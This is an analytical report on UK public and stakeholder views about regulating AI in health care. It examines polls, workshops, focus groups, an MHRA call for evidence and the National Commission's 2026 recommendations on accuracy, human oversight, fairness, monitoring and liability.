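The annual survey did not establish whether people would accept unsupervised AI if it made fewer mistakes than doctors. King's came close to asking this when it gave people a list of circumstances and asked them to select any in which they would be comfortable with AI making decisions about their care without a professional's review.

More than a third (36%) said a professional would always have to review the decision. For minor or non-urgent conditions, 27% would be comfortable without a review. The share was 23% once AI had proved as accurate as professionals, and also 23% once it had proved more accurate. In return for much shorter waits, 16% would accept unreviewed decisions.

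Higher accuracy attracted no more people, which is strange because anyone satisfied by equal accuracy should also be satisfied by better accuracy, and some others probably would be too. Some people may have ticked only the option that best described their view, in which case more than 23% would accept a tool that outperforms doctors. Still, the figure would have to be far higher to support the claim that the public cares about a human check only because it prevents errors.

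Another question produced a similar result. If an NHS-approved AI disagreed with their doctor's diagnosis, 55% would want a second doctor to review it, 26% would leave the decision to their own doctor, and 9% would want to hear about the disagreement and decide for themselves. Only 7% would follow the AI if evidence showed it was more accurate than doctors in that type of case. Choosing a second doctor in a poll has no downside for the respondent, which makes that answer attractive, but 7% is still low. The biomedical engineers similarly found that more than 70% of people rejected AI taking over doctors' roles, and that people were uncomfortable with AI acting alone even if it made fewer mistakes. Their participants were reluctant partly because they thought AI would not take their feelings into account, which better accuracy would not fix.

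Trust in doctors has limits. King's asked people whether they would trust a doctor or an AI system more to get the right outcome in four tasks. For half the sample, King's described the doctor as "at the end of a long and busy shift".

| Task | Trust the doctor more | Trust the tired doctor more |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological therapy | 78% | 55% |
| Deciding the order of treatment in A&E | 65% | 50% |
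| Predicting who is most at risk of a stroke | 58% | 45% |
| Detecting skin cancer from photographs | 51% | 40% |

The doctor had far more support than the AI in every task, even when described as tired. AI did best on skin cancer, where that description raised the share trusting it more than the doctor from 17% to 24%. But support for the doctor fell by 11 to 23 points when those few words were added. This suggests that when people ask for human oversight, they have in mind a rested, attentive doctor, whom the NHS cannot always supply.

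Among people aged 65 and over, 47% said a professional must always review AI decisions, compared with 21% of those aged 18 to 24, even though the younger group was more opposed to clinical AI overall. Young people may object to something other than a lack of professional review, such as losing contact with a doctor, but the King's data cannot confirm this.

### Chatbots instead of a GP

These findings concern AI that the NHS chooses, but many people now also use chatbots such as ChatGPT for health advice on their own. In the King's poll, 15% of adults had done so instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service, and 25% as well as contacting one. One in ten had used a chatbot for mental health therapy or support instead of seeing a trained professional. In total, 866 of the 2,093 respondents, or about four in ten, had used a chatbot for some health purpose.

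An earlier poll for Healthwatch England, the official body that speaks for patients, gave much lower figures. The Independent's *Many seek health advice from AI chatbots and social media* (2025) reported that 9% of men and 7% of women in England used chatbots for health advice and information. King's asked whether people had ever done this, so someone who asked ChatGPT one question two years ago would count, while people who say they "use" chatbots for advice may do so regularly. Use was probably also growing. Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026) reports that 89% of the comments about AI that Healthwatch received in 2025 came in the second half of the year. Neither poll should be taken as a measure of how often people consult a chatbot.

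People in the King's poll who had used chatbots for health were asked for their top three reasons. They most often chose convenience (46%), curiosity (45%) and doubt about whether the problem was serious enough for a GP (39%). A quarter said they had been waiting too long for the NHS, and only 14% chose the quality of the advice. So people do not necessarily turn to a chatbot because they trust it. The December poll also found lower trust in chatbots than in traditional sources of health advice. Trust rose considerably if the AI came through the NHS or a health professional.

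Most worryingly, 21% of these users, or around 9% of all adults in the sample, had at some point decided against seeking professional advice because of something a chatbot told them. Some will have avoided an unnecessary GP appointment for a cold, but others may have had something serious, and the poll cannot distinguish between them. However, 76% said a chatbot had encouraged them to seek professional help at least once, and 59% thought using one had been good for their physical health. Users' own assessments are weak evidence of safety, because people who were wrongly reassured might not know it yet.

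This use also makes it important whether the Commission's recommendations cover consumer chatbots, because a person who stays at home after being reassured by a chatbot gets none of the human oversight that the public wants in the NHS.

### Thirty-two earlier studies

For its rapid review in December 2025, the Health Foundation looked for original research on UK attitudes to AI in health care published since 2020. It screened 503 papers and kept 32, which included surveys, interviews and studies that combined the two. The reviewers then grouped the findings by theme.

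In most of the studies, a majority of participants found AI acceptable, especially when it supported professionals instead of replacing them. The most consistent condition was human oversight. Evidence that the tool works, explainability, data security and fairness also mattered, though the findings on these were not always consistent. Few studies dealt directly with regulation, and those that did raised concerns about accountability, access and harm. The review is therefore good evidence that people want a human involved, but it contains very little about what the law should require.

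The agreement between the 32 studies is weaker evidence than one would expect from so many, because they varied widely in quality and many had small samples that did not represent the population. Most also asked about hypothetical cases, and repeating such questions across studies does not show how patients react to a real AI diagnosis.

The King's poll offers limited evidence on whether experience with AI makes patients more comfortable with it. Among the 171 people who said a GP or other professional had used an AI chatbot in a consultation with them, 54% were comfortable with it and 28% were not. Among everyone else, 24% thought they would be comfortable and 55% thought they would not. Experience may reassure people, but the 171 had also noticed the chatbot, perhaps because their doctor explained it, and patients who already liked AI may have been more willing to have it used. Testing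 the effect of experience would require questioning the same patients before and after their doctors start using AI.

In a second review in February and March 2026, the Foundation used 16 studies and four interviews with experts to examine how researchers classify the harms of medical AI. Besides misdiagnosis, the harms included bias, breaches of privacy, patients' loss of control and loss of trust between people. The Foundation found limited evidence of how often they occur in practice, and no existing classification that gave regulators everything they would need to decide which to tackle first.

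The public shares some of these worries more than others. In the King's poll, 49% expected AI to damage patients' relationships with the people who treat them, and 40% expected it to make health records less secure. Only 16% thought AI would make the treatment of different ethnic groups less fair, while 35% thought it would make it fairer and 39% expected no difference. Patients can't see whether a tool misses more cancers in one ethnic group than in another, so regulators will have to look for this bias even if few people ask them to.

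## The public workshops and their five principles

The polls mostly recorded first reactions. The Health Foundation commissioned the workshops to find out what members of the public would want from regulators after learning about the subject and debating it.

Above all, participants wanted AI tools to be accurate and clinicians to oversee them. They valued faster care, but only from tools that met both conditions. They accepted lighter rules for low-risk tools and wanted monitoring to continue after approval. Much of this matches the polls, but the workshops add an order of importance and a standard for accuracy. A regulator would find that standard hard to apply as it stands.

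### How the workshops produced the principles

Ipsos ran three workshops, partly online and partly in person, with an average of 26 people from each of York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. Ipsos and the MHRA both gave the total as 78 in September, but an official count in June was 75. The difference is too small to affect the findings.

After the experts' briefing, participants looked at real uses of AI and different ways to regulate it. A regulator has to decide, for example, how much evidence to demand before a tool goes on sale, how far to rely on checks afterwards, and whether to treat a tool that detects cancer the same way as one that writes letters.

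Thornton and colleagues set out five principles based on these discussions. The MHRA named four of them in its press release:

- Accuracy is the public's top priority.
- Human oversight is a critical condition for using AI.
- Regulation should be proportionate to the risks.
- AI should not result in worse care for any group.

The fifth principle probably concerns monitoring after approval, which is among the key findings Ipsos published. It could instead concern telling patients when AI is used, because the MHRA wrote that the Commission's recommendations on both subjects respond to this research.

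### As good as a clinician with enough time

According to Ipsos, participants generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as "the relevant clinician, given enough time in ...". "Enough time" most naturally refers to the clinician, so the tool would have to match a doctor who can study a scan properly, not one who is rushing through the end of a long list. The phrase could also mean that the tool gets time to prove itself in use, which would be a much easier test at the start. Ipsos calls the standard a high bar, so the stricter reading is probably right.

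On that reading, a tool must do more than improve on the care patients currently get. Suppose a specialist with enough time finds 90 of every 100 cancers on a certain type of scan, but only 84 at the end of a long shift. A tool that finds 87 would help the patients whose scans are read at the end of the shift, but it would still fail the participants' test.

The standard is still less strict than the one many people chose in the December 2025 poll, which required AI to be at least as safe as the best health care professionals. The "relevant clinician" is presumably an ordinary competent one. Discussion may have made people more realistic, but this is only a guess because the poll and the workshops involved different people and questions.

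A regulator would first have to decide who the relevant clinician is. If a GP uses an AI tool to judge photographs of moles, the regulator could compare the tool with the GP, who would otherwise decide whether to refer the patient, or with a dermatologist, who knows much more about skin cancer. A tool could easily be better than most GPs and worse than most dermatologists. Comparing it with the GP makes sense if it only helps with referrals. If it sends patients home without a referral, there is a good case for comparing it with the dermatologist, because no specialist will see those patients afterwards.

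Clinicians who have enough time are also hard to find in a real-world setting. Researchers can give radiologists a quiet room and as long as they like, but radiologists do not normally work that way. Observing them in a busy hospital shows how they perform with interruptions and a backlog. The participants' benchmark is a doctor working under conditions that the NHS often cannot provide, so a study would have to create them specially.

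Even with the right clinician, "at least as good" can be hard to judge because there are two kinds of error. Suppose 1,000 people have a scan and ten of them have cancer. A radiologist finds nine of the cancers and calls back 50 healthy people for further tests, while an AI tool finds all ten and calls back 90. Someone who fears a missed cancer would prefer the tool, but someone who has had an unnecessary biopsy might not. The extra appointments would also take up time other patients need.

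Proving that a tool meets the standard can take many patients. Suppose specialists find 90% of cancers and a regulator wants good evidence that a new tool finds at least 88%. If the tool is really as good as the specialists, and its results on the same scans differ from theirs for one cancer in ten, a study would need about 2,000 confirmed cancers by the usual statistical conventions. If one scan in 100 shows a cancer, the study would need about 200,000 scans.

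Researchers can avoid this by building a test set with a far higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would see. This is much cheaper, but the setting is no longer real-world, and radiologists who know that cancers are common in the test may look harder for them. The participants' wish for real-world evidence therefore makes their accuracy standard much more expensive to meet, especially for rare diseases.

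For some uses of AI, there is no agreed right answer to check its output against. A biopsy can usually show whether a lump is cancer, but experienced nurses may disagree about which of two patients in A&E should be seen first, and nobody finds out what would have happened in the other order. Researchers can compare the AI with a panel of experts, but this measures agreement with the panel, which may be wrong.

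Regulators can still sensibly start with the participants' standard by asking, for any clinical tool, which clinician would otherwise do the job and how well they would do it if they weren't rushed. Makers could answer by naming the comparison and giving figures for both kinds of error. But two regulators who accepted the standard could reach opposite decisions about the same product.

### Human oversight of an accurate tool

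Participants generally saw AI as something to support clinicians, not replace them. Ipsos reports that they considered human oversight an important safeguard, particularly for higher-risk uses such as diagnosis. The MHRA's wording, "a critical condition for the use of AI", is stronger. A regulator might relax oversight for a tool with an excellent record if it is one safeguard among several, but not if it is a condition of use.

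A clinician's check can help even when an AI tool is already as good as the clinician, because each can catch the other's mistakes. If the AI and the radiologist each miss ten cancers in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated, only about one cancer in 100 will be missed by both. The check adds little if both miss the same difficult cancers.

The benefit also depends on whether the radiologist forms a separate opinion of the scan before seeing the AI's answer. A radiologist who sees "no abnormality" first may look less carefully. Two readers also produce more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, again independently, and the hospital recalls everyone either of them flags, nearly 10% of healthy people will have to come back.

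Oversight also takes some of the time that AI is supposed to save. The participants saw reducing paperwork as a particular benefit of AI, but a doctor who checks every line of an AI-written note may not finish much sooner than one who writes it. They insisted more strongly on oversight for diagnosis, which is reasonable given this problem, because a few extra minutes are most likely to prevent serious harm there.

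The two highest priorities could eventually conflict. If a tool became clearly more accurate than the clinicians overseeing it, some of their corrections would be mistakes, and a hospital might get better results by letting them overrule it less often. Participants preferred AI as a support, which suggests that many would still want a clinician in charge. Oversight also gives patients someone to question and hold responsible, which better accuracy would not provide.

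### Why speed came second

The participants wanted shorter waits, but Ipsos reports that they considered speed "a secondary benefit unlocked only after accuracy and oversight are assured". They apparently wanted speed to count only among tools that had already met the requirements for accuracy and oversight, so a large gain in speed would not make up for even a small shortfall in accuracy.

There are good reasons to put safety before speed. A quick result that wrongly reassures a patient can delay treatment by far more than the original wait, and correcting mistakes takes up appointments. This priority also fits the annual survey, in which the Health Foundation found that 70% put a human check ahead of fast test results. Workshop participants had time to consider the waiting lists and still put safety first, so the survey result was probably not just a hasty answer to a forced choice.

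However, applying the rule strictly could harm patients, because waiting is dangerous too. Suppose an AI tool finds 88 of every 100 cancers on the day of the scan, while specialists find 90 but take six weeks. The tool fails the accuracy standard, but patients as a group would be better off with it if several of the 90 became much harder to treat during those six weeks.

Participants might have made an exception for such a case, or they might have said that the NHS should hire more specialists. A general preference for safety over speed is little help when delay also puts patients at risk, so it would be worth asking participants directly, with realistic figures for the missed cancers and the delay.

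### Lighter rules for low-risk tools

Participants favoured strict requirements for AI that helps make diagnostic decisions and would accept lighter ones for administrative tasks. This principle alone settles little, because device law already classifies products by risk, and hardly anyone thinks letter-writing software should go through the same tests as software for finding tumours.

The hard part is deciding how risky a particular tool is. A booking system that offers patients the next free appointment is administrative. If the same system starts to give earlier appointments to people whose messages sound urgent, it is doing triage, even though patients might see the same screen. Respondents to the December poll considered triage one of the least acceptable uses of AI.

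The participants would accept lighter requirements only if robust oversight remained in place for all uses. They had good reason, because administrative mistakes can have medical consequences. A patient who gets a letter with the wrong date may miss a cancer scan. A clerk's mistake usually affects one patient, but a software fault can put the wrong date in thousands of letters before anyone notices.

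"Robust oversight" could mean several things, with very different costs. If a hospital sends 2,000 AI-written letters a day and staff have to read each one, it may as well have people write many of them. Reading a sample of 50 a day and watching for a rise in missed appointments would be much cheaper and would catch most widespread faults, but not an error in a single letter. Participants who accepted lighter rules for paperwork presumably did not want every letter read.

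Under any of these meanings, participants wanted regulation to cover more than medical device law now does, since that law does not cover many AI note-takers and other administrative tools. They supported less regulation for low-risk tools but still wanted them covered.

### No worse care for any group

The principle that AI should not result in worse care for any group can rule out a tool that is more accurate than specialists on average. Suppose a tool finds 92% of cancers across all patients, compared with 90% for specialists, but only 80% in an ethnic minority that makes up 5% of patients. The tool meets the accuracy standard overall but fails this principle, because specialists would have found more of the cancers in that group.

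The principle is less clear when everybody gains but some gain more than others. If specialists find 90% of cancers in both Black and white patients, and a new tool finds 91% in Black patients and 95% in white patients, both groups get better care than before, but Black patients now get worse care than white patients. A regulator who rejected the tool would prevent this new inequality but leave more cancers undetected in both groups. Approving it on condition that the maker works to close the gap seems better, though the regulator would have to enforce that condition.

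Testing for such gaps is harder than testing overall accuracy. In a study with 2,000 cancers, a group that makes up 5% of patients would contribute only about 100. If the tool found 90 of them, chance alone would make its detection rate for that group uncertain by about six percentage points either way, so the study could easily fail to detect that the tool was five points worse for them. Testing combinations, such as older women from one ethnic minority, would need even more data.

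Care can also get worse for a group even when the software works equally well for everyone. If a GP surgery moves its bookings to an AI system and cuts its telephone staff, patients without a smartphone may wait longer. Thornton and colleagues mention widening inequalities among the risks of AI in health care. A regulator that tests only the product would miss these delays, because they result from the surgery's decision to cut telephone staff.

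Fairness became one of the workshops' five principles, although few people in the King's College London poll expected AI to make the treatment of different ethnic groups less fair. This may be partly because participants learned about bias and took it seriously. But the organisers had also decided beforehand to ask how people would weigh equity against accuracy and speed. The principle is therefore better evidence that people care about fairness when someone raises it than that they would have raised it themselves.

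### Monitoring, accountability and the power to step in

In addition to approval, participants wanted continuous monitoring of AI systems in use, clear accountability, and regulators who could intervene if problems emerged. This follows from their standard that a tool must be as accurate as a clinician in a real-world setting, because a test before sale can show only that the tool was good enough where and when it was tested.

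Monitoring works much better when someone combines results from many hospitals. Suppose a tool used to miss 10% of cancers and, after an update, misses 15%. A hospital that sees 20 cancers a month would go from an average of two misses a month to three, which could easily be mistaken for chance. It would need about 250 cancers, or just over a year of data, to have a good chance of detecting the change. If 20 such hospitals used the same tool and shared their results, they would reach that number in less than three weeks.

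This assumes that the hospitals know about the misses. A missed cancer may come to light only months later, when the patient returns with symptoms, and someone then has to check the old scan and record the AI's mistake. Continuous monitoring would therefore require hospitals to follow up patients and link the outcomes to particular versions of the software. Monitoring could detect other warning signs sooner, such as a sudden fall in the number of scans the tool flags, but these would show only that something had changed, not whether it had changed for the worse.

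Regulators with the power to step in would also need options other than a ban. A hospital that has relied on an AI tool for two years may no longer have enough staff to read every scan promptly without it, so suddenly switching it off could harm patients too. Depending on the fault, a regulator might do better to make the company restore the previous version, or to stop the tool's use for one group of patients while specialists read their scans. Participants wanted regulators to be able to act, and all these options would allow that.

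The participants' wish for clear accountability leaves open who should be responsible, and the King's poll found the public divided on this. But people can reasonably want to know in advance whom they could complain to, even if they have no firm view on who it should be.

### How far the findings can be trusted

The workshops are most useful for explaining the poll answers. A survey can show that people want accurate AI and human checks. Workshop participants wanted a check even on tools that met a high standard, and they accepted lighter rules only with continued oversight. These conditions matter a great deal to a regulator but are almost impossible to capture in a multiple-choice question.

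The 78 participants' opinions are not independent. People in a discussion influence one another, as they are meant to, and a persuasive speaker can sway a whole table. The participants came from three different places, so one person is unlikely to have swayed them all. But a slanted briefing or an unusually vivid example could have affected every group in the same way.

The choice of examples probably mattered a lot, as the wording of questions does in polls. Participants who spent an hour discussing a tool that speeds up stroke treatment might well set different rules from those who spent it discussing a note-taker that invented a symptom. The options for regulation could have a similar effect, because people tend to choose among the approaches they are shown. Support for risk-proportionate rules, which are already the basis of the law, would be more impressive if participants had thought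 of them unprompted.

The Commission's observers are a smaller worry. People who know policymakers are in the room may be more polite about the policymakers' plans, although they may also take the task more seriously. The Commission was meant to help get AI to patients faster, so participants who were being polite would probably have favoured speed. Instead, participants put speed second and set an accuracy standard that will be inconvenient for almost everyone who wants quick adoption.

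Ipsos writes that participants "generally" expected AI to match the clinician and saw it as a support, so some presumably disagreed. Even eight dissenters would be about a tenth of the participants, and a tenth of the public is several million people. A consistent minority in the December poll said AI would never be safe enough, and at least one person in the workshops probably held that view too.

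It is also unclear how much discussion changed people's minds. Workshop participants put accuracy first, while respondents to the annual survey split evenly between accuracy and explanation, but this difference does not prove that anyone changed their view. To show a change, researchers would need to ask the same people the same questions before and after the workshops, and preferably also ask a similar group twice without their attending.

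Thornton and colleagues describe the exercise as "UK-wide", but the workshops were held only in two English cities and one Welsh one. About one in nine people in the UK lives in Scotland or Northern Ireland, so a proportionate sample of 78 would have included eight or nine of them. Their views on whether AI should be accurate may not be very different, but each nation runs its own health service. Northern Ireland also follows EU device law, so its residents would have had reason to discuss a different set of rules.

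A citizens' jury in Ireland, run by a different organiser, reached broadly similar conclusions. Ryan (2025), in *Citizens' jury recommends transparency and patient choice around AI use*, reported that 24 people met between September and December 2024 and made 25 recommendations. The jurors supported early use of high-quality, low-risk AI tools under human monitoring, and called for strong regulation. This makes it less likely that the British findings on risk and oversight resulted from Ipsos' materials, but the Irish jury was even smaller and worked in a different health system.

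The Irish jurors emphasised patient choice, and most respondents to the King's poll wanted to be able to opt out of AI, but none of the four principles that the MHRA named covers patient choice. The workshops and the jury may have differed because they were asked different questions. A workshop on what regulators should prioritise leads people to talk about products and standards, whereas a jury on AI in health care as a whole has more reason to discuss what happens between a patient and a doctor.

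If a group makes up 2% of the population, a broadly representative sample of 78 people will on average include only one or two of its members, who may find it hard to speak up in a room where nobody else shares their experience. The MHRA therefore commissioned National Voices, a coalition of health and care charities, to hold separate discussions with people whom standard deliberative research may underrepresent. National Voices' *Good regulation for AI in healthcare* covers young people, unpaid carers and people with a learning disability.

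## Focus groups, the call for evidence and the open public meeting

National Voices held its discussions in March 2026 with 26 people: 11 aged 16 to 25, nine unpaid carers and six with a learning disability. Like the participants in the Health Foundation's workshops, they wanted safe tools and clinicians in charge. They also wanted to be able to opt out of AI, speak to a person and get information in plain language.

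Anyone else could contribute through the call for evidence, which drew 761 responses, or an online public meeting, which 363 people attended. Both numbers are small compared with the 12,000 people the MHRA says the Commission heard from. About nine in ten of those people answered a survey.

### Who took part in the focus groups

National Voices worked with Carers UK, the Association for Young People's Health, and Learning Disability England. The three charities found the participants and helped run three two-hour online sessions, with support adapted to each group. Participants discussed three uses of AI: a scribe, a system that judges how urgent a case is and books the appointment, and a tool that helps with diagnosis.

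Charities can reach people whom a polling company would easily miss. But people in touch with a charity may know more about their rights, or be more used to speaking up, than others in the same position. Meeting online made it easier for many participants to attend but shut out people who cannot get online, which is unfortunate because digital exclusion was one of the participants' main concerns.

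The groups were far too small to show how common any view is or to identify every need. If one in ten people with a learning disability had a particular difficulty with AI, the chance that none of the six participants had it would be slightly more than even. A need that nobody mentioned may still be common. The needs that participants mentioned are real, and a regulator can act on many of them without knowing exactly how many people share them.

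### Safety, speed, fairness and openness

National Voices found that participants broadly supported AI, provided it came with safeguards and human oversight. The three groups discussed four trade-offs and gave similar answers for different reasons.

All three groups put safety ahead of innovation. They judged a tool by what would happen if it made a mistake, whether someone could spot and correct the mistake, and who would be affected. Device law takes little account of who would be affected, because it classifies a product mainly by its purpose. Yet a booking error that is a nuisance to a patient who rings up to complain can be dangerous for one who finds the phone difficult. This may be why the people with a learning disability wanted a much stricter limit on errors and ruled out AI for some high-stakes decisions. Young people worried that an NHS under pressure would use AI to take shortcuts.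 Carers doubted that AI could pick up emotional context, such as an exhausted person's tone when they say they are coping.

When weighing speed against scrutiny, participants wanted rigorous testing before use, monitoring afterwards and a way to stop a system that caused harm. Young people expected the rules to be in place before AI spread widely. People with a learning disability wanted clear proof of safety and warned that a serious mistake could easily destroy trust. Carers asked for practical measures, such as clear benchmarks and a way to halt a tool. A long wait for a diagnosis affects carers as well as patients, and carers disagreed about how much speed to give up for reassurance.

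When weighing equity against efficiency, participants regarded exclusion as a safety risk, because a patient who cannot use the booking system may not get care in time. Young people wanted makers to test tools on different groups before release. People with a learning disability described the barriers they face with digital-first services. Carers feared a two-tier system and wanted other routes to stay open, which would use up some of the money the AI was meant to save.

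Young people were concerned about AI being used without their being told, and about the involvement of private companies. Carers wanted to know who else could see health data and whether anyone used it for purposes beyond care. People with a learning disability wanted simple explanations and a consent process they could follow.

Participants cared more about who would be held responsible for harm than about a technical explanation of how the AI worked. This may help explain why half the public in the annual survey chose being able to explain AI's results over accuracy. Some of them may have wanted to know what the AI was doing in their care and who was responsible for it, which is much easier to tell them than how a model reached its answer.

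### Opting out and reaching a person

The wish to opt out came up in all three focus groups. Most respondents to the King's College London poll also chose an opt-out, but from a short list of options. The focus groups make it less likely that the wording of the poll question produced that result.

The three requests depend on one another. The right to refuse AI is of little use to someone who cannot understand the notice explaining it, and a patient who refuses needs a person to turn to. A notice on a hospital website, which can be enough under current law, may be hard for a patient with a learning disability to understand and may not give them a person to contact. Some patients might not need an opt-out if they could reach a person. A hospital could use AI to offer everyone an appointment, with a number to ring for anyone who has trouble with it. This would cost less than running a separate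 booking service for people who refuse.

The discussions also offer possible reasons why young adults were less positive about AI in the polls, which the Health Foundation could not explain. Emma Rigby, head of the Association for Young People's Health, told National Voices that people often assume the young are enthusiastic about everything digital. The 11 young participants were familiar enough with AI to worry about consent, confidentiality and whether it had been tested on people like them. Eleven people are too few to show that these worries explain the national result, but a future survey could ask about such worries.

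### Who answered the call for evidence

The call for evidence ran from 19 December 2025 to 2 February 2026, according to the summary of responses that the MHRA (2026) published in June. Of the 761 responses, 511 came from individuals and 238 from organisations, and the other 12 respondents did not say which they were. The organisations included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the British Medical Association, Privacy International and Heidi, which makes an AI scribe.

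Patients, members of the public and health professionals together made up 59% of the individuals, or about 300 people, so patients and the public alone must have numbered fewer than 300. Every question was optional, so even fewer may have answered any given one.

A single response can also draw on the views of many people. RSN's *Have Your Say on How AI Is Regulated in Healthcare* (2026), a notice from a rural services network, invited patients to complete a Patients Association survey that would inform the charity's submission. That submission counts as one response, the same as an individual's, however many patients contributed to it.

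The results for each group are more informative than the totals. HTN reported that 73% of all respondents thought the current rules were insufficient on safety and performance, but that figure would have been different if more companies or fewer patients had replied.

### Too loose for patients, too restrictive for companies

In the patient and public group, 77% called the current rules too loose or somewhat loose. Among industry respondents, 65% called them too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. More health professionals considered the rules loose than restrictive (52% to 37%), while more health care providers considered them restrictive than loose (48% to 38%).

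The two sides may disagree less than these figures suggest, because the question put two different problems on one scale. The MHRA asked about the framework's "impact on innovation", but defined "too loose" as "risks patient safety" and "too restrictive" as "stifles innovation". A company that found the approval process slow but also thought competitors could sell products with too little evidence could not report both.

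Patients and companies may also have had different products in mind. A patient who learns that an AI scribe can fall outside device law has reason to call the rules loose, while a company waiting for an approved body to review its scan reader has reason to call them restrictive. Both could be right, and a regulator could tighten the rules for scribes and speed up reviews of scan readers.

In every group, including industry, between 57% and 65% of respondents disagreed that the current requirements for clinical evidence were sufficient. These majorities don't show that respondents wanted stricter evidence rules, and most industry respondents had called the framework restrictive. A manufacturer may think the requirements insufficient because they don't explain what evidence an AI product needs, and industry respondents did ask for clearer guidance.

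Patients also wanted more radical change than the other groups. Among patients, 34% chose significant reform and 35% chose a complete overhaul, while between 54% and 59% of most other groups chose significant reform. More than 80% of every group wanted some change, but people who are content with the rules have little reason to answer questions about them.

### Privacy and monitoring

The groups disagreed most about data. Among patients and the public, 82% considered the rules on data governance and privacy insufficient, and 57% felt strongly about it. In industry, 48% considered them sufficient and 37% insufficient. Some patients objected to companies profiting from NHS data without a fair return to the public.

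This complicates the demand for monitoring, which a majority of every group supported but which relies on patients' records. Respondents warned that monitoring must not give manufacturers inappropriate access to confidential data. Similarly, the young people in the focus groups supported learning from errors, as long as it didn't widen access to data that identifies people.

Hospitals could address much of this concern by checking the AI's results against the records and giving the company only totals. But a company trying to find out why its tool missed a particular tumour may need to see the scan. The polls covered oversight and privacy in separate questions, so they could not show how much of one people would give up for the other.

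Some respondents to the call for evidence did not realise that the Yellow Card scheme, through which people report suspected side effects to the MHRA, also covers medical devices, including those that use AI. The MHRA can publicise this without knowing exactly how many people are unaware of it. Health professionals added that staff report too few safety incidents in general because of heavy workloads.

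### Who should be responsible for harm

Most respondents in every group thought liability law was either unfit for AI or incomplete, but the groups differed on how serious the problem was. In the patient and public group, 75% called existing laws unfit, as did 50% of health professionals and 49% of providers. In industry, 62% thought existing laws work in most cases but leave some uncertainty, and 14% thought them sufficient.

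The MHRA then asked where liability should lie when a patient is harmed. It suggested considering cases where a professional overrules an AI tool that was correct or follows one that was wrong. Doctors could be blamed in either case, and this would be hard to avoid because a doctor who needs the tool's help won't always know when it is wrong.

Some respondents wanted the professional to be liable as the person who makes the final decision. Others chose the hospital or surgery that introduced the tool, and others chose the manufacturer, which they expected to keep its product safe after sale. Many wanted liability shared among these parties. The MHRA summarised these written answers without counting them, so the most common view is unknown. The King's poll found the public divided as well.

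The principle of "shared responsibility" is easy to agree with but gives an injured patient little help in working out whom to claim against. One industry organisation proposed a more useful rule, that responsibility should depend on "who controls what". The maker would be responsible if an update made a tool less accurate, and a hospital would be responsible if it used the tool on children when the maker had tested it only on adults. The rule is harder to apply when several things went wrong together, or when nobody can establish why the AI gave its answer.

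At the Commission's expert roundtable at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, participants from 18 organisations pointed out that patients may not know AI influenced their care. These patients may never think to ask whether the AI was at fault, which is a practical reason to tell them it was used. The Commission later recommended that health bodies work together to ensure access to redress.

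At a separate meeting, eight organisations, mostly companies, worried that clinicians could become "liability sinks", blamed for faults in systems they do not control. The companies preferred clearer guidance to new legislation. Their concern for clinicians may be sincere, but they also have an interest in avoiding laws that would shift more liability to them.

### The public meeting of 20 May

On 20 May 2026 the Commission's chair and deputy chair and the MHRA's chief executive took questions in an hour-long "Ask Me Anything" webinar. Of the 928 people who registered, 363 joined live. The panel received 180 questions, 79 of them in advance, and most went unanswered during the meeting because there was too little time.

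People asked about safety, accountability, fairness, human oversight, patient choice and the use of data. Their questions about diagnosis and treatment showed more worry than those about paperwork, as in the polls. Many asked how anyone would monitor AI that changes after approval.

The questions asked at the meeting are weak evidence of what the public thinks. The meeting took place at 9.30 on a Wednesday morning, when many people are at work, and was open to charities and other interested organisations as well as patients. Questions also do not always reveal opinions. Someone who asks who is liable for a mistake may be a worried patient or a lawyer seeking information.

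The invitation may have shaped the questions too. The MHRA's *National AI Commission* (2026) listed patient safety among the possible subjects and reported that earlier participants had emphasised safety, clarity about the use of AI, and human oversight. All three came up at the meeting. The meeting was more useful as a chance for people to question the Commission's leaders before the recommendations were finished than as evidence of public attitudes.

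### Who the 12,000 people were

When the Commission published its recommendations, Denniston said it had "heard from more than 12,000 people", including patients, carers, clinicians and people who build AI. The MHRA called this the largest engagement of its kind on regulating health care technology in the UK. Its press release did not break down the figure, but the published numbers roughly indicate its sources.

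| Source | People or responses |
|---|---|
| Annual survey 2025, public | 8,000 |
| Annual survey 2025, NHS staff | 2,027 |
| December 2025 poll | 2,214 |
| Call for evidence | 761 |
| Public meeting, live audience | 363 |
| Roundtables with professional bodies | 117 |
| Health Foundation workshops | 78 |
| National Voices focus groups | 26 |

These add up to 13,586, though some people probably took part more than once. The two roundtables on liability are missing because only the number of organisations is known. The first three rows, all surveys, account for 12,241, or 90%. Without the annual survey, the total would be only about 3,600, so the MHRA must have included it. The MHRA may have left out the workshops, which the press release described as "additional", but that would lower the total by only 78.

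The foreword to the Commission's recommendations, which the MHRA published, lists "large-scale surveys" among the ways people contributed. But "heard from" suggests that people could say what was on their minds, and survey respondents could only choose from set answers. Only about 220 of the people in the table took part in a roundtable, workshop or focus group, and more than half of those represented professional bodies.

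The timing makes the phrase even more of an overstatement. The annual survey was nearly over when the MHRA launched the Commission, so most of the 12,000 respondents had probably already answered. The Health Foundation was also running the survey for itself, not on the Commission's behalf.

Using existing survey data was sensible, and the large number of participants supports the broad findings on safety and human checks, because thousands of people answered questions about them. It does not strengthen findings from the small discussions, such as the stricter limit on errors that the group of six people with a learning disability requested.

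## What the National Commission recommended

The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) lists the three areas they cover: proportionate regulation throughout a product's life, responsibility across the whole health system, and trust, transparency and predictability. *AI in healthcare*, a summary of the call for evidence by the law firm Browne Jacobson, had concluded that the rules needed significant reform but not a complete overhaul. The Commission proposed roughly that, keeping medical device law but changing parts of it and giving hospitals and health departments more to do.

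Some of the recommendations, as worded, require very little. Of the five that Robinson reproduces, one is for the MHRA to "consider" regulating software by its functions, another is for it to update the Medical Devices Regulations "as necessary", and a third is for it to "continue" matching surveillance to risk. The government accepted all 44 recommendations, but accepting a recommendation to consider a change does not commit it to making that change.

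The table lists the main proposals. The last column is an estimate based on the current rules, because several proposals could begin as guidance and later become legal duties.

| Proposal | Who would have to act | What it would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| Staged authorisation | MHRA, makers, selected hospitals and surgeries | New regulations, money for supervision |
| Regular performance reports | Makers, MHRA | Guidance, then regulations to make reports compulsory |
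| Better Yellow Card reporting | MHRA, health care staff | Money and publicity |
| Updates approved in advance | Makers, approved bodies, MHRA | New regulations and detailed guidance |
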